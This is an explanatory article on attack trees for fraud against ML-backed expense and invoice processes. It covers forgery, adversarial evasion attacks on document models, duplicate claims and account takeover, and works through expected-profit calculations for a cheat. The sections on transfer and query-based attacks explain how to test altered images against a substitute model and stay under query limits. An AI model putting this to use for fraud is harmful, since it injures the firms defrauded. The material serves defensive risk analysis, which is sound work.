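# Attack trees for business processes that rely on machine learning: how forgery, adversarial inputs, duplicate claims and system access combine in fraud

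## What is a business process backed by machine learning, and how can it be cheated?

A business process backed by machine learning, or ML-backed process, is a routine in which a machine-learning model reads, classifies or judges a case before a company pays or gives approval. Companies handle supplier invoices, expense claims, cheques and insurance claims this way. Someone submits a document, software turns it into data, and the data determine whether the company pays. Straight-through processing is the trade term for handling a case from submission to payment without human review.

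People cheat such processes by forging documents, altering an image so that only the model misreads it, submitting a genuine receipt twice, or gaining access to the records behind the model. Some combine these methods. Security analysts use an attack tree to compare these options. It is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the possible steps towards it underneath.

Accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers, now processes many invoices without a person. *AP in 2026* (Bartolini, 2026) surveyed 194 accounts-payable, finance and purchasing leaders between March and May 2026. On average, their organisations processed 38.3% of invoices straight through, with no human involvement, while 19.9% became exceptions, meaning a problem held them up. The 38.3% figure doesn't show how many invoices a machine-learning model handled, since an invoice that matches a purchase order can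 clear on simple rules. Of the organisations surveyed, 58% were using or piloting AI in accounts payable, and most of those were still at the pilot stage. A payments vendor sponsored the survey, and more than half of the respondents work at companies with over $1 billion in revenue, so results may differ for small firms.

Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) reports in its benchmarks for 2025 that the fifth of enterprises with the lowest costs and fastest handling processed over 1.8 times as large a share of their invoices straight through as their peers did. Some insurers have gone further. The US insurer Lemonade says in its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) that, by its own count, roughly 55% of claims are automated from start to finish, though in many cases a person also reviews the incident before approval.

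### One claim from upload to audit

Suppose an employee comes back from a trade fair with a restaurant receipt for 84 euros. She photographs it and uploads it to the company's expense app. So far the process involves only a form and no model, and only the employee claiming the money has looked at the receipt.

The app then cleans up the image by straightening the page, cropping out the background and raising the contrast. Some products do this with a small model that finds the edges of the paper, and others use ordinary image processing. Nobody normally looks at the result. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) lists low resolution, cropping and curved paper among the main things to test for in receipts.

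The next step is optical character recognition (OCR), usually done by a model, which turns the picture into words and records each word's position on the page. A second model picks out the fields the firm needs (merchant, date and amount). *Robustness Evaluation of Transformer-based Form Field Extractors via Form Attacks* (Xue, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard design at the time. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes in the words with their positions and gives each word a score for each field. For each field, the software keeps the word with the highest score, if that score clears a threshold (0.1 in their setup). On the restaurant receipt, "84.00" gets the highest score for the total partly because it is next to the word "Total". When Xue and colleagues removed such labels from a test set of 338 real invoices, the extractor's F1 score,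 which combines wrong and missed fields in one number, fell from 70.0 to 59.1.

Accuracy has risen since then. *AccountAgent* (2026) describes an accounting system that recognises more than thirty kinds of document, including expense-reimbursement forms, with accuracy above 99%. Some newer systems skip the separate OCR step and use a single model to extract fields directly from the image. A system with high average accuracy can still make costly errors. Lonkar gives the example of a system that reads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, a small error in the text that makes the payment ten times too large.

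The steps right after extraction follow ordinary rules, and *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025) describes a typical set. The software checks that each field has the right format and a value in a plausible range. It checks for duplicates by comparing the submission with earlier ones using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. Items that the models read with low confidence go to a person, and no one at the firm sees the receipt before then. A log records every step, including manual overrides.

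A model also produces the fraud score, which estimates how suspicious the claim is from factors such as the claimant's history, the merchant, the amount and the timing. Lemonade's version, called Forensic Graph, searches for links between signals that a person would consider trivial or miss entirely.

An approval rule then combines the results. It can be a few lines of plain logic that pay the claim if the amount is under the limit, the duplicate check found nothing and the fraud score is low, and otherwise send it to a person. The 84-euro dinner passes, so payment software, which contains no model, transfers the money to the bank account on file.

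The last chance for a person to review a claim is the audit, perhaps months later, when an auditor samples paid claims. Fraud can take much longer to surface. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people inside organisations, reported by the investigators who worked on them. Expense reimbursement schemes figured in 13% of the cases. They ran for a median of 18 months before detection, longer than any other way of stealing from an employer that ACFE timed, and cost a median of $36,000. ACFE puts the typical loss at $1,900 a month, which a cheat could reach with a handful of ordinary-looking claims. These figures exclude frauds that were never found.

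The division of work between rules and models keeps changing. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate AI agents for capturing invoices, matching them with orders, preventing fraud and handling exceptions. The exception-handling agent can resolve an exception by itself, which removes one of the checks a clerk used to make.

Combining models also creates weaknesses that none of them has alone, and improving each model's accuracy separately does not fix them. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users and found that vulnerabilities often came from the program logic that combined the outputs of several models. Models also often act on other models' outputs. If text recognition lets through a picture that is not a receipt, the extractor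 may still return a merchant and an amount, and the fraud model will then score meaningless values.

### The example firm

An invented firm that runs the process just described makes it easier to compare ways of cheating. The firm pays claims of up to 400 euros automatically unless a check flags them, and a human approver can release up to 20,000 euros. A failed attempt costs the cheat 200 euros on average, including wasted time and preparation and a small chance of something much worse, such as losing a job. All three amounts are assumptions.

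These figures already show why the limits matter. If each failed attempt loses 200 euros, someone who tries for the full 400 euros comes out ahead when more than one attempt in three succeeds, because two failures use up the gain from one success. At 20,000 euros, one success would pay for a hundred failures. A loss of 200 euros is surely too low for the larger sum, since a firm would investigate a failed claim of that size much more closely, but the gap between the two cases is wide. The calculation should include failures because attackers seldom succeeded at the first try in the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, even when they knew every component in detail.

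It is unclear how much protection the approver provides. She sees the receipt next to the fields that the software has filled in, and it is easy to confirm what is already there. Lonkar therefore wants firms to record how often reviewers accept a machine's errors and how often they change correct output, rather than assume that a human checkpoint makes the process safe.

### Four routes and four kinds of cheat

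Of the organisations in Bartolini's survey, 41% reported more fraud activity than the year before and 28% did not. The remaining 31% were unsure or did not keep track. At the example firm, four basic routes lead to an unjustified payment:

- A visible forgery is a false document whose false content a person would read just as the machine does. The dinner cost 84 euros and the receipt now shows 384.
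- An adversarial input is one that only the machine gets wrong. The model reads 384 where a person still reads 84.
- A duplicate is a genuine receipt that someone submits twice, or that two colleagues who shared the dinner submit once each.
- With access to the underlying system, the cheat can leave the document alone and change the amount, the bank account or the approval in the records.

ACFE sorts expense schemes differently, into overstated expenses, fictitious expenses, multiple reimbursements and mischaracterised expenses. An employee mischaracterises an expense by, for instance, claiming a private dinner as a business one. The receipt is real, the model reads it correctly and nobody has claimed it before, so the employee needs no technical step, only a false statement about the dinner's purpose.

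How someone can cheat the process depends on their access to it. A customer or supplier can usually only send in documents and see whether the money arrives. An employee also knows the limits, which kinds of claim attract questions and what a normal month looks like in the team. An insider with approval rights can release up to 20,000 euros and has little need to fool a model. An outside intruder starts with no rights but may gain the rights of any of these people with a stolen password.

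In ACFE's figures, the median loss rose with the perpetrator's position, from $50,000 for an ordinary employee to $125,000 for a manager and $475,000 for an owner or executive. These medians cover all kinds of insider fraud, and executives have access to larger sums, so weaker checks can explain only part of the difference. Losses were also higher when people worked together, with a median of $324,000 in cases with three or more perpetrators, against $55,000 for a single one. At the example firm, a claimant with a crude forgery and an approver willing to accept it would together get past a check that might have stopped the claimant alone.

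### The terms used for attacks on models

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "evasion attack" for an attack that alters the input to a model already in use without affecting its training. The altered input is the adversarial input, which NIST calls an "adversarial example". Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023), in *Adversarial AI in Insurance*, give an example from their own related work. A small change to an X-ray image, invisible to the human eye, led a model to classify a benign tumour as malignant, which would have entitled the patient to a much larger refund.

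Evasion attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can compute which small changes to an input will push the output towards a wrong answer. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. NIST also recognises intermediate grey-box attacks, for example when a firm has adapted a published model and the attacker knows the design but not the final parameters. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates the adversarial input using a substitute model and then submits it to the real one, hoping that both make the same mistake.

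In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness on Document Image Classification*, a team at the French bank Crédit Agricole tested white-box, black-box and transfer attacks on models that sort scanned pages into 16 categories, such as email, advertisement and news article (Fronteau, Paran and Shabou, 2023). The attacks could make only very small changes to each pixel. One undefended model sorted 90.8% of 1,000 test pages correctly before any attack. The stronger white-box attacks reduced this to zero, and a black-box attack reduced it to 2.5%. Transfer attacks, which used images made on a substitute model, reduced it only to about 84%.

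Someone cheating on expenses would face a harder task than these researchers did. Their black-box attacker saw the model's score for every category, whereas a claimant learns only whether the firm paid. The researchers also counted any wrong category as a success, but a cheat needs an error that raises the amount.

Failed attempts also cost the cheat money. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. At the example firm, each query is a submitted claim, and if only a hundred of them counted as failed attempts, the cheat would lose 20,000 euros trying to gain 400. In a transfer attack, the cheat experiments on a substitute model instead, where failed attempts take little more than computing time and the firm never sees them. Transfer attacks are therefore relevant to a firm like this one, even though few of the altered images may work on its own model.

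## What is an attack tree, and what can be calculated from it?

To draw an attack tree, an analyst starts with the attacker's goal, breaks it down into steps, and breaks those down further until more detail would add nothing. The steps at the bottom are the leaves. The analyst gives each leaf a value, such as what the step costs the attacker, and uses these values to calculate one for the goal, such as the cost of the cheapest attack.

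Schneier (1999) explained the method in *Attack Trees* using a safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so opening the safe is an OR node. Learning the combination by eavesdropping is an AND node, because the owner has to say the combination aloud and the attacker has to be listening.

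The idea is older than the article. Engineers already drew fault trees, which break down the failure of a technical system in the same way, and Wideł, Audinot and colleagues (2019) have no doubt that fault trees inspired Schneier's way of calculating. In *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (2008), Jürgenson and Willemson credit a researcher named Weiss with the first such trees for information systems. A patent application Schneier filed in December 1996 already describes trees with values for cost, time or probability.

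A small tree for the example firm looks like this as an outline:

- Get an unjustified payment (OR)
  - Submit a forged receipt
  - Submit a genuine receipt a second time
  - Use system access (AND)
    - Obtain an approver's login
    - Change a payment record without anyone noticing

The tree has four leaves. Adversarial inputs would add another branch, and Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023) propose special nodes for such attacks in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*. To build a tree, Schneier advises writing down every attack one can think of, having someone else add more, and repeating this, over several months if necessary. The result doesn't account for any route that nobody thought of, however cheap it is.

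### A tree stands for its routes

Two analysts will rarely draw the same attack tree for the same firm, so it helps to have a rule for when two trees are equivalent. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) treats a tree as the set of its routes, where a route is a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal. Two trees are equivalent if they have the same routes.

The analyst finds the routes by working up from the leaves. A leaf has one route, the leaf itself. An OR node has all the routes of its children. For an AND node, the analyst joins one route from each child, in every possible combination. At the example firm, the AND node has the single route {login, record change}, and the goal has three routes: {forgery}, {duplicate} and {login, record change}. Mauw and Oostdijk's example, a tree of ways to get a free lunch, has six routes, including ordering a meal and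 leaving through the bathroom window.

Intermediate nodes do not appear in the result. If an analyst grouped the forgery and the duplicate under a heading such as "cheat with a receipt", the tree would look different but have the same three routes. Mauw and Oostdijk think such groupings reflect how the analyst worked and have no bearing on the attacks. Their definition also leaves out the order of the steps.

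### Passing values up the tree

Listing every route and its cost soon becomes unmanageable, because *n* leaves allow 2ⁿ combinations. Schneier's shortcut works up from the leaves, giving each OR node the cost of its cheapest child and each AND node the sum of its children's costs. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the analyst can ignore every attack that costs more than that.

In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If that person got a pay rise and the bribe went up to $80,000, the cost of reaching the goal would rise only to $60,000, because hiring thugs to threaten the person would become the cheapest such attack.

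The same procedure works for other values with other rules. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, list the common ones:

| Value for the goal | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | smallest | sum |
| Highest chance of success | largest | product |
| Shortest time, one step after another | smallest | sum |
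| Shortest time, all steps at once | smallest | largest |
| Lowest skill needed | smallest | largest |
| Greatest damage | largest | sum |

In one example, an attacker wants a PIN code and can either steal a notebook, with a chance of 0.07, or attack the encryption in two steps, with chances of 0.95 and 0.01. The AND node for the encryption gets the product of its two steps, 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The goal gets the larger of 0.07 and 0.0095, which is 0.07.

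Taking the largest probability at an OR node assumes that the attacker picks one route and sticks to it. Someone who submits both a forged receipt, with a 0.5 chance of being paid, and a duplicate, with a 0.3 chance, has a chance of 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 of getting at least one paid, provided that the two outcomes are independent. Multiplying probabilities at an AND node also assumes that the steps are independent.

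Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when the shortcut gives the same answer as the full list of routes. The main condition is that the AND rule distributes over the OR rule. For cost, this means *a* + min(*b*, *c*) = min(*a* + *b*, *a* + *c*). If an attacker has to get past a lock and then open a door, adding the cost of opening the door to the cost of the cheapest way past the lock gives the same answer as adding it to the cost of every way past the lock and then taking the lowest total.

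They also found that the cost of defending against every route fails the test, although it seems a reasonable quantity to calculate. An AND node takes the smallest value, because blocking one step blocks the route, and an OR node takes the sum, because the defender has to block every alternative. Suppose a burglar must steal the key, force the lock or pick it, and then open the door. Blocking any one of the first three steps costs 2, and blocking the door costs 3. The list of routes gives 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while the shortcut gives the smaller of 6 and 3, which is 3, and a spreadsheet would return either figure without a warning.

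### Three routes at the example firm

Cost and probability leave out what the attacker stands to gain. In 2006 Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, modelled attackers who are out for profit, and combined the two values with gains and penalties. A simple version for the example firm is

expected profit = *pG* − *c* − (1 − *p*)*F*

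where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *c* the cost and *F* the loss on failure, which is 200 euros at this firm. The original model, as Jürgenson and Willemson set it out, has penalties for each step and also allows for a penalty after a success. The version here has no penalty for success and charges *F* once per route.

All the numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works, and they don't indicate what fraud really costs. Amounts of money are in euros.

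| Route | Cost | Chance of success | Gain | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged receipt | 10 | 0.5 | 400 | 90 |
| Duplicate receipt | 5 | 0.3 | 400 | −25 |
| System access | 1,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 820 |

The forgery has an expected gain of 0.5 × 400 = 200 euros. Subtracting the cost of 10 and the expected loss of 0.5 × 200 = 100 leaves an expected profit of 90 euros. The duplicate has an expected gain of 120, a cost of 5 and an expected loss of 140, so the cheat loses 25 euros on average. System access needs two leaves. Getting the approver's login costs 1,000 and has a 0.2 chance of working, and changing the record costs nothing and has a 0.5 chance of going unnoticed. The AND node therefore has a cost of 1,000 and a 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 chance of success, and the expected profit is 2,000 − 1,000 − 180 = 820 euros.

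Which route looks most worrying depends on the value the analyst chose. The duplicate claim is cheapest, the forgery is most likely to succeed, and system access is most profitable. A firm that looked only at cost would focus on preventing duplicate claims, even though a cheat would lose money on them on these figures.

Small changes in the inputs can change which attacks are profitable. If the duplicate claim had a 0.35 chance of success instead of 0.3, it would make a profit of 5 euros. System access yields 820 euros only because the loss on failure is low. If that loss exceeds about 1,010 euros, forgery becomes the better choice, and above about 1,110 euros system access loses money. The formula covers only a single attempt. Ten forged receipts would bring in 900 euros on average, more than one attempt at system access, if each still had a 0.5 chance of success.

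Schneier stressed that a tree is useful only together with knowledge of the attacker, since people differ in skill, access, money and willingness to take risks. At the example firm, an approver already has the login, so that leaf costs her nothing and always succeeds. This raises the expected profit of the same route from 820 to 9,900 euros. She would break even only if failure cost her 20,000 euros. Losing her job could plausibly cost that much, so the result for an approver depends almost entirely on how likely she thinks she is to be caught and what the consequences would be.

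### Why profit is harder to pass upward

The three profits above are calculated for complete routes. Buldas and colleagues instead calculated profit at every node and kept the best child at each OR node. Jürgenson and Willemson showed that this method can give wrong results, because it assigns the entire gain to a step halfway down the tree that earns nothing by itself.

Suppose the cheat at the example firm has a second way of getting the login, which costs 2,500 euros and has a 0.3 chance of working. If getting the login is valued at the full 20,000 euros, the cheaper first way makes a profit of 2,840 euros and the second makes 3,360, so the calculation keeps the second. But the cheat must still change the record, which works only half the time. Over the complete route, the first way makes 820 euros and the second only 330.

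Jürgenson and Willemson also objected that equivalent trees could have different profits, and that an attacker may do better by trying several alternatives at once. In their example, the attacker needs step C and either A or B. Each step has a 0.8 chance of success and expected expenses of 1,100, and the gain is 10,000. With A and C, the attacker expects a profit of 4,200. Trying B as well raises the overall chance of success from 0.64 to 0.768 and the expected profit to 4,380, even after paying for B.

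Their own method considers every set of leaves that reaches the goal, including sets with more leaves than necessary, and picks the most profitable. This removes all three faults, but the computing time can grow exponentially with the number of leaves. They limited their tests to trees with at most 27 leaves because larger ones took too long.

### A step that serves two branches

In real trees, the same leaf often contributes to more than one branch. Suppose the analyst splits system access at the example firm into changing the record and releasing the payment, and both require the approver's login. The cheat needs to get that login only once, but simple upward calculation counts it in both branches. The login's cost becomes 2,000 euros instead of 1,000, and the chance of getting it is multiplied in twice, which lowers the overall chance from 0.1 to 0.02. The expected profit of 820 euros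 becomes an expected loss of 1,796 euros, and the analyst would wrongly dismiss the most profitable route.

Whether this is an error depends on what the shared leaf means. Mauw and Oostdijk let a leaf occur more than once in a route, so a shared leaf in their trees is a step the attacker performs twice. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives an example where either reading makes sense. An intruder has to pass a turnstile and then a door. Forging a badge that works at either barrier costs $100, distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. If each barrier needs its own badge, the cheapest attack is to distract the guard and follow an employee, which costs $110. If one badge works for both, the cheapest attack is to forge it for $100. At the example firm, the login really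 would cost 2,000 euros if the firm required a different approver for each step.

*An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) notes that the literature contains several incompatible definitions of what counts as an attack and of how to calculate its value. Anyone who reports a figure from a tree with shared leaves should therefore state which definition they used.

Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg fit most of the existing calculations into a single framework by changing what the analyst passes up the tree. For the turnstile and the door, the simple method passes up two numbers, $30 and $80. Their method can pass up the lowest cost of every combination: $0 for neither barrier, $30 for the turnstile alone, $80 for the door alone and $100 for both. The AND node then uses the $100 figure, which counts the shared badge only once.

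The simple method still calculates some values correctly when leaves are shared. For example, the skill a route requires is the highest skill required by any of its steps, and counting a step twice does not change a maximum. Double counting can, however, change cost and probability. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that calculating these is NP-hard when leaves are shared, so nobody expects to find a method that is fast for every tree.

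A binary decision diagram often keeps the work manageable. It turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about the leaves, and each leaf appears at most once on any path. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give an example in which the goal requires "*a* or *b*" and also "*b* or *c*", with costs of 3, 2 and 4. The simple method picks *b* for both conditions, counts its cost twice and returns 4. The diagram starts with *b*. If the attacker performs it, both conditions hold and the cost is 2. If not, the attacker needs both *a* and *c*, which cost 7 together. The correct answer is the lower of the two, 2. The diagram can grow exponentially in the worst case, and its size depends heavily on the order of the questions, but in practice it often stays small.

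*Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025), which studies trees that also have nodes for defences, shows that counting a shared step twice can change which attack appears cheapest. It uses a published tree about stealing money from a bank account, in which phishing can yield both the username and the password. With phishing counted twice, the cheapest attack on the undefended account used a cash machine and cost 90 units. A decision diagram, which counted it once, gave 80 units for phishing followed by an online transfer. A bank relying on the first result would have monitored the wrong channel. The correct method is much slower on big trees. It took roughly 1,000 seconds for random trees with 300 to 325 nodes, while the simple method took about a thousandth of a second.

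### Dependent steps and the order of steps

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.5 for system access assumes that getting the login and having the changed record go unnoticed are independent. This is doubtful, because a firm that fails to protect a login may also be careless about checking its records. The chance that the change goes unnoticed, given that the login worked, might then be 0.8, and the expected profit would be 2,032 euros instead of 820. If the use of the login instead triggered closer checks and the chance fell to 0.25, the cheat would expect to lose 190 euros.

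For a single pair of dependent steps, the analyst can use the conditional probability. Larger trees may have many such links, and Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, combine the tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram that records how the chance of each event depends on other events. A firm using this method must still estimate the conditional probabilities, which may be even harder to estimate than the ordinary ones.

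Some steps in an attack must happen in order. For example, a cheat must obtain a login before using it to change a record. A sequential AND node expresses this by requiring its children to succeed from left to right, which an ordinary AND node does not do. *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) dates the formal definition to 2015 but adds that people had used such nodes long before. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the example of a pickpocket who walks beside a victim and waits for a traffic accident to distract him, since an accident before they meet would not help the thief.

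The order of the steps doesn't change the total cost of carrying them all out, but it affects time and expected spending. If the login takes three days and the record change takes one, the sequence takes four days, while doing both in parallel would take three. An attacker can also give up after a failed step. If the login costs 1,000 euros, the record change costs 500, and only one attempt in five gets as far as the record change, the expected cost is 1,100 euros instead of 1,500. Jürgenson and Willemson acknowledged that their profit calculation ignores this, since it assumes that the attacker tries every step in the chosen set. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left efficient calculation for trees with both sequential nodes and shared leaves as an open problem.

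### Keeping more than one value

An analyst can compare attacks on several measures at once by calculating a Pareto front, which is the list of attacks that no other attack beats on every measure. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2023), in *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees*, illustrate it with a factory. A cyberattack costs the attacker 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Forcing a door costs 2 units and does only $10,000 of damage, so it is left off the list. Doing both costs 3 units and does $210,000 of damage, and forcing the door to plant a bomb costs 5 units and does $310,000. Both of these options are on the list, along with the cyberattack alone.

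A Pareto front also solves the problem of the two logins at the example firm. For a fixed gain, expected profit rises with the chance of success and falls with cost. The analyst can therefore keep every option that no other option beats on both, pass them all up the tree, and calculate profit only at the end. One login is cheaper and the other is more likely to work, so the analyst keeps both until the record change has been included, when the cheaper login gives the higher expected profit.

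Which attacks stay on the firm's list depends on the values the analyst includes. If the tree records only the attacker's cost and chance of success, system access drops off, because the forgery is cheaper and more likely to succeed. System access stays on the list if the tree also records the attacker's gain, which is 20,000 euros for system access and 400 euros for the forgery.

Computing a front can take a long time. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga proved that even the simplest version of the cost-damage problem is NP-complete, so again no known method is fast for every tree. Real trees are often much easier. They analysed a tree with 22 leaves about attacks on a sensor network that tracks giant pandas. Checking all four million or so combinations took 34 hours, while a method that works upward from the leaves and discards options that cannot be on the front took 0.04 seconds. For a second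 tree, which had shared leaves, they turned the problem into linear equations and inequalities for standard optimisation software and cut the time from 80 seconds to 0.4. They had no comparable method for trees that combine shared leaves with probabilities. The example firm's tree becomes one of these once its login serves two branches, but its four leaves give only sixteen combinations, which an analyst can check by hand.

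## How do you draw the tree for a process that contains a model?

In the example firm's small tree, each leaf has one cost and one chance of success. A leaf such as "make the model misread the receipt" doesn't fit this pattern, because a model has no single failure rate. One method of altering images may succeed nine times in ten and another hardly ever. These rates also depend on how much the attacker knows about the model, and they can change when the firm retrains it.

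The firm can measure these rates by running thousands of altered images through its own model and counting the mistakes, whereas it can only guess how often someone would steal an approver's login. The count should exclude mistakes that the model would make without the attack. In the Crédit Agricole tests, for example, transfer attacks added only about 7 percentage points to the model's existing error rate.

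A misreading also doesn't help the attacker unless some ordinary steps succeed. The altered file has to reach the model with the alteration intact, the claim has to pass the other checks, and some attackers first need a way to test their images on the model. The tree therefore has to combine an error rate from an experiment with much rougher estimates for these steps.

### Separating the model from the ordinary steps

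Yamaguchi and Aoki split each attack into making an adversarial input and getting it to the model. Their trees have method leaves for the first part and ordinary leaves for the second. Each scenario node represents one complete attack and has two children. One lists methods, any of which is enough, and the other lists ordinary steps, all of which must succeed. Attribute nodes above the scenarios sort them by features such as how much the attacker knows, and the root is the attacker's goal.

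In one of their scenarios, the attacker wants a car to misread a stop sign. The ordinary steps are getting information about the model and putting stickers on the sign. The method is RP2, which designs the stickers. The attribute nodes above this scenario show that the alteration is physical, that the attacker computes it over many rounds for one particular sign, and that the attack is white-box.

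The values pass up the tree as follows:

- method = error rate × frequency of use
- list of methods = the largest value among them
- list of ordinary steps = the product of their chances
- scenario = list of methods × list of ordinary steps
- attribute nodes and root = weighted sum of their children

The frequency of use is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how easy a method is to apply. In their tests, Yamaguchi and Aoki gave 0.9 to methods that attackers can find ready-made in software libraries and 0.7 to the others, such as RP2, which was available only as experimental code.

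Suppose, using invented inputs, that a method at the example firm has an error rate of 0.9 and a frequency of 0.5, so its value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If no other method has a higher value, the list of methods also gets 0.45. The altered image has a 0.5 chance of reaching the model intact, and the claim has a 0.8 chance of passing the other checks, so the ordinary steps get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The scenario's value is 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18.

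Yamaguchi and Aoki also give a procedure for building the tree, because few analysts know both security and machine learning well. The analyst first lists the published attack methods and their attributes in a table, then writes scenarios until each method appears in at least one, and then turns every scenario into a branch. Branches with the same attributes at the top can share those nodes.

The weights have to suit the process. For road signs, Yamaguchi and Aoki expect physical attacks to be more frequent, because a digital attacker has to intercept images between the camera and the model. In an expense app, digital attacks are easier because the claimant supplies the image file.

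### Averages and individual attackers

The weighted sum describes a population of attackers. Suppose the firm has three scenarios for adversarial inputs, with values of 0.05 for a white-box attack, 0.10 for a transfer attack and 0.18 for an attack that uses repeated queries. If 10% of attackers choose the first, 30% the second and 60% the third, the root's value is 0.005 + 0.03 + 0.108 = 0.143. A single attacker who can choose freely would pick the third, which would make the root's value 0.18.

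This matters most when the firm closes a route. If it blocks repeated queries completely and the weights stay the same, the root falls by about three quarters, from 0.143 to 0.035. But the attackers who relied on queries may move to another route, which is known as displacement. If they all switch to transfer attacks, the root falls by only about a third, to 0.095.

The frequency of use causes a similar problem lower in the tree. It's useful for estimating how often a method will turn up, but it doesn't apply to a cheat who already has the method working. Her chance of success is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, twice the scenario's value. At the example firm, attempts for 400 euros pay off only if more than one in three succeeds, so the attack is worth trying at her chance but not at the scenario's value. The frequency can also make the formula pick the wrong method. A method with an error rate of 0.6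 and a frequency of 0.9 has a value of 0.54, higher than the 0.45 of the method that works nine times in ten, although a determined attacker would prefer the latter.

Attackers who can test their images before submitting them have a further advantage that the model's error rate doesn't reflect. *Craft Adversarial Data*, an entry in MITRE's public D3FEND catalogue, notes that an attacker with the model's internals or query access can verify an attack before using it. Suppose a method works on only 10% of receipts, and a cheat with a copy of the firm's model tries it on 30. If the results are independent, she has a 96% chance of finding at least one receipt that works, and she can submit only that one. Her leaf should therefore have a probability close to 1, rather than the 0.1 that the formula would start from.

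The example firm is better off drawing a separate tree for each type of attacker, leaving out the frequencies, and taking the best scenario at each OR node. The weighted sum is still useful for estimating how many successful attacks to expect in a year, if the firm has some evidence for the weights.

### Tests on three image-recognition systems

Yamaguchi and Aoki tested their method on models that recognise road signs, diagnose pneumonia from chest X-rays and classify pictures of clothing. They used 13 attack methods and 50 test images for each system. The road-sign tree had 68 nodes, including 9 leaves for attack methods and 23 for ordinary steps, and a root value of 0.0000539. The root value for the clothing system was 0.00105.

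These totals are small largely because Yamaguchi and Aoki gave every ordinary step a chance between 0.01 and 0.1. Two steps at 0.1 make the total a hundred times smaller, regardless of the model's error rate. The error rates are also imprecise, since with only 50 images a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The totals are therefore better for comparing defences on the same system than for predicting how often attacks would succeed.

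For the clothing system, Yamaguchi and Aoki compared four defences:

| Defence | Value at the root |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00105 |
| Adversarial training | 0.00158 |
| Making substitute models less accurate | 0.00104 |
| Making query access harder to get | 0.000538 |
| Limiting the number of queries | 0.0000279 |
| Adversarial training and a query limit | 0.0000131 |

Adversarial training (training the model on altered images) made the system look more vulnerable. It stopped the white-box attacks and most of those that used a substitute model, but one query-based method became more successful. Queries were the most heavily weighted way in, so the total rose by half. Adversarial training helped once a query limit had blocked that way in. A firm that tested each defence alone would therefore have rejected adversarial training, even though the two defences together cut the original total by a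 factor of about 80.

The figure for the query limit assumes that blocked attackers give up. The weights were 0.6 for query-based attacks and 0.3 for attacks through a substitute model, so if all the blocked attackers switched to substitutes, the total could be up to three times as high, or roughly 0.000084. That is still about a twelfth of the figure with no defence, so the limit looks worthwhile even then.

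### Counting queries

The same tree gives the smallest number of queries that a black-box attack needs. The analyst labels each method leaf with the number of queries the method uses to make an altered image, and each ordinary step with any queries it needs, such as those for learning what outputs the model can give. A scenario's number is the smallest number among its methods plus the total for its ordinary steps. Every node above takes the smallest number among its children. The analyst leaves out white-box branches, since those attackers can work without queries.

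The minimum was 215 queries for the road-sign system and 50 for the clothing system. On the clothing system, the attacker would use the 50 queries to learn about the model's outputs before training a substitute on public data. Every method that worked by querying the model directly needed more than 50, so Yamaguchi and Aoki could set a limit that blocked all the direct methods.

At the example firm, each query is a claim, and 50 failed claims would cost a cheat as much as 25 successful ones bring in. An employee submitting such odd claims would probably attract attention before reaching 50. The minimum cost doesn't measure how well the cheapest attack works, so the firm should also consider the chance of success.

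### Letting software find the routes

An analyst drawing a tree by hand can overlook a route. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) used software to derive the routes from a description of the system. They extended MulVAL, an open-source tool that builds an attack graph from facts about a network, such as which machines can reach each other, and rules about what each attack requires. The graph has AND and OR nodes like a tree, but one step can lead to several others, so a shared step needs to appear only once.

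The extension adds facts about models, such as where the training data are and who can change them. One of its rules covers a black-box evasion attack in which the attacker sees only the model's decisions. The rule requires a vulnerable model, a malicious person who can query it, and knowledge of the task the model performs.

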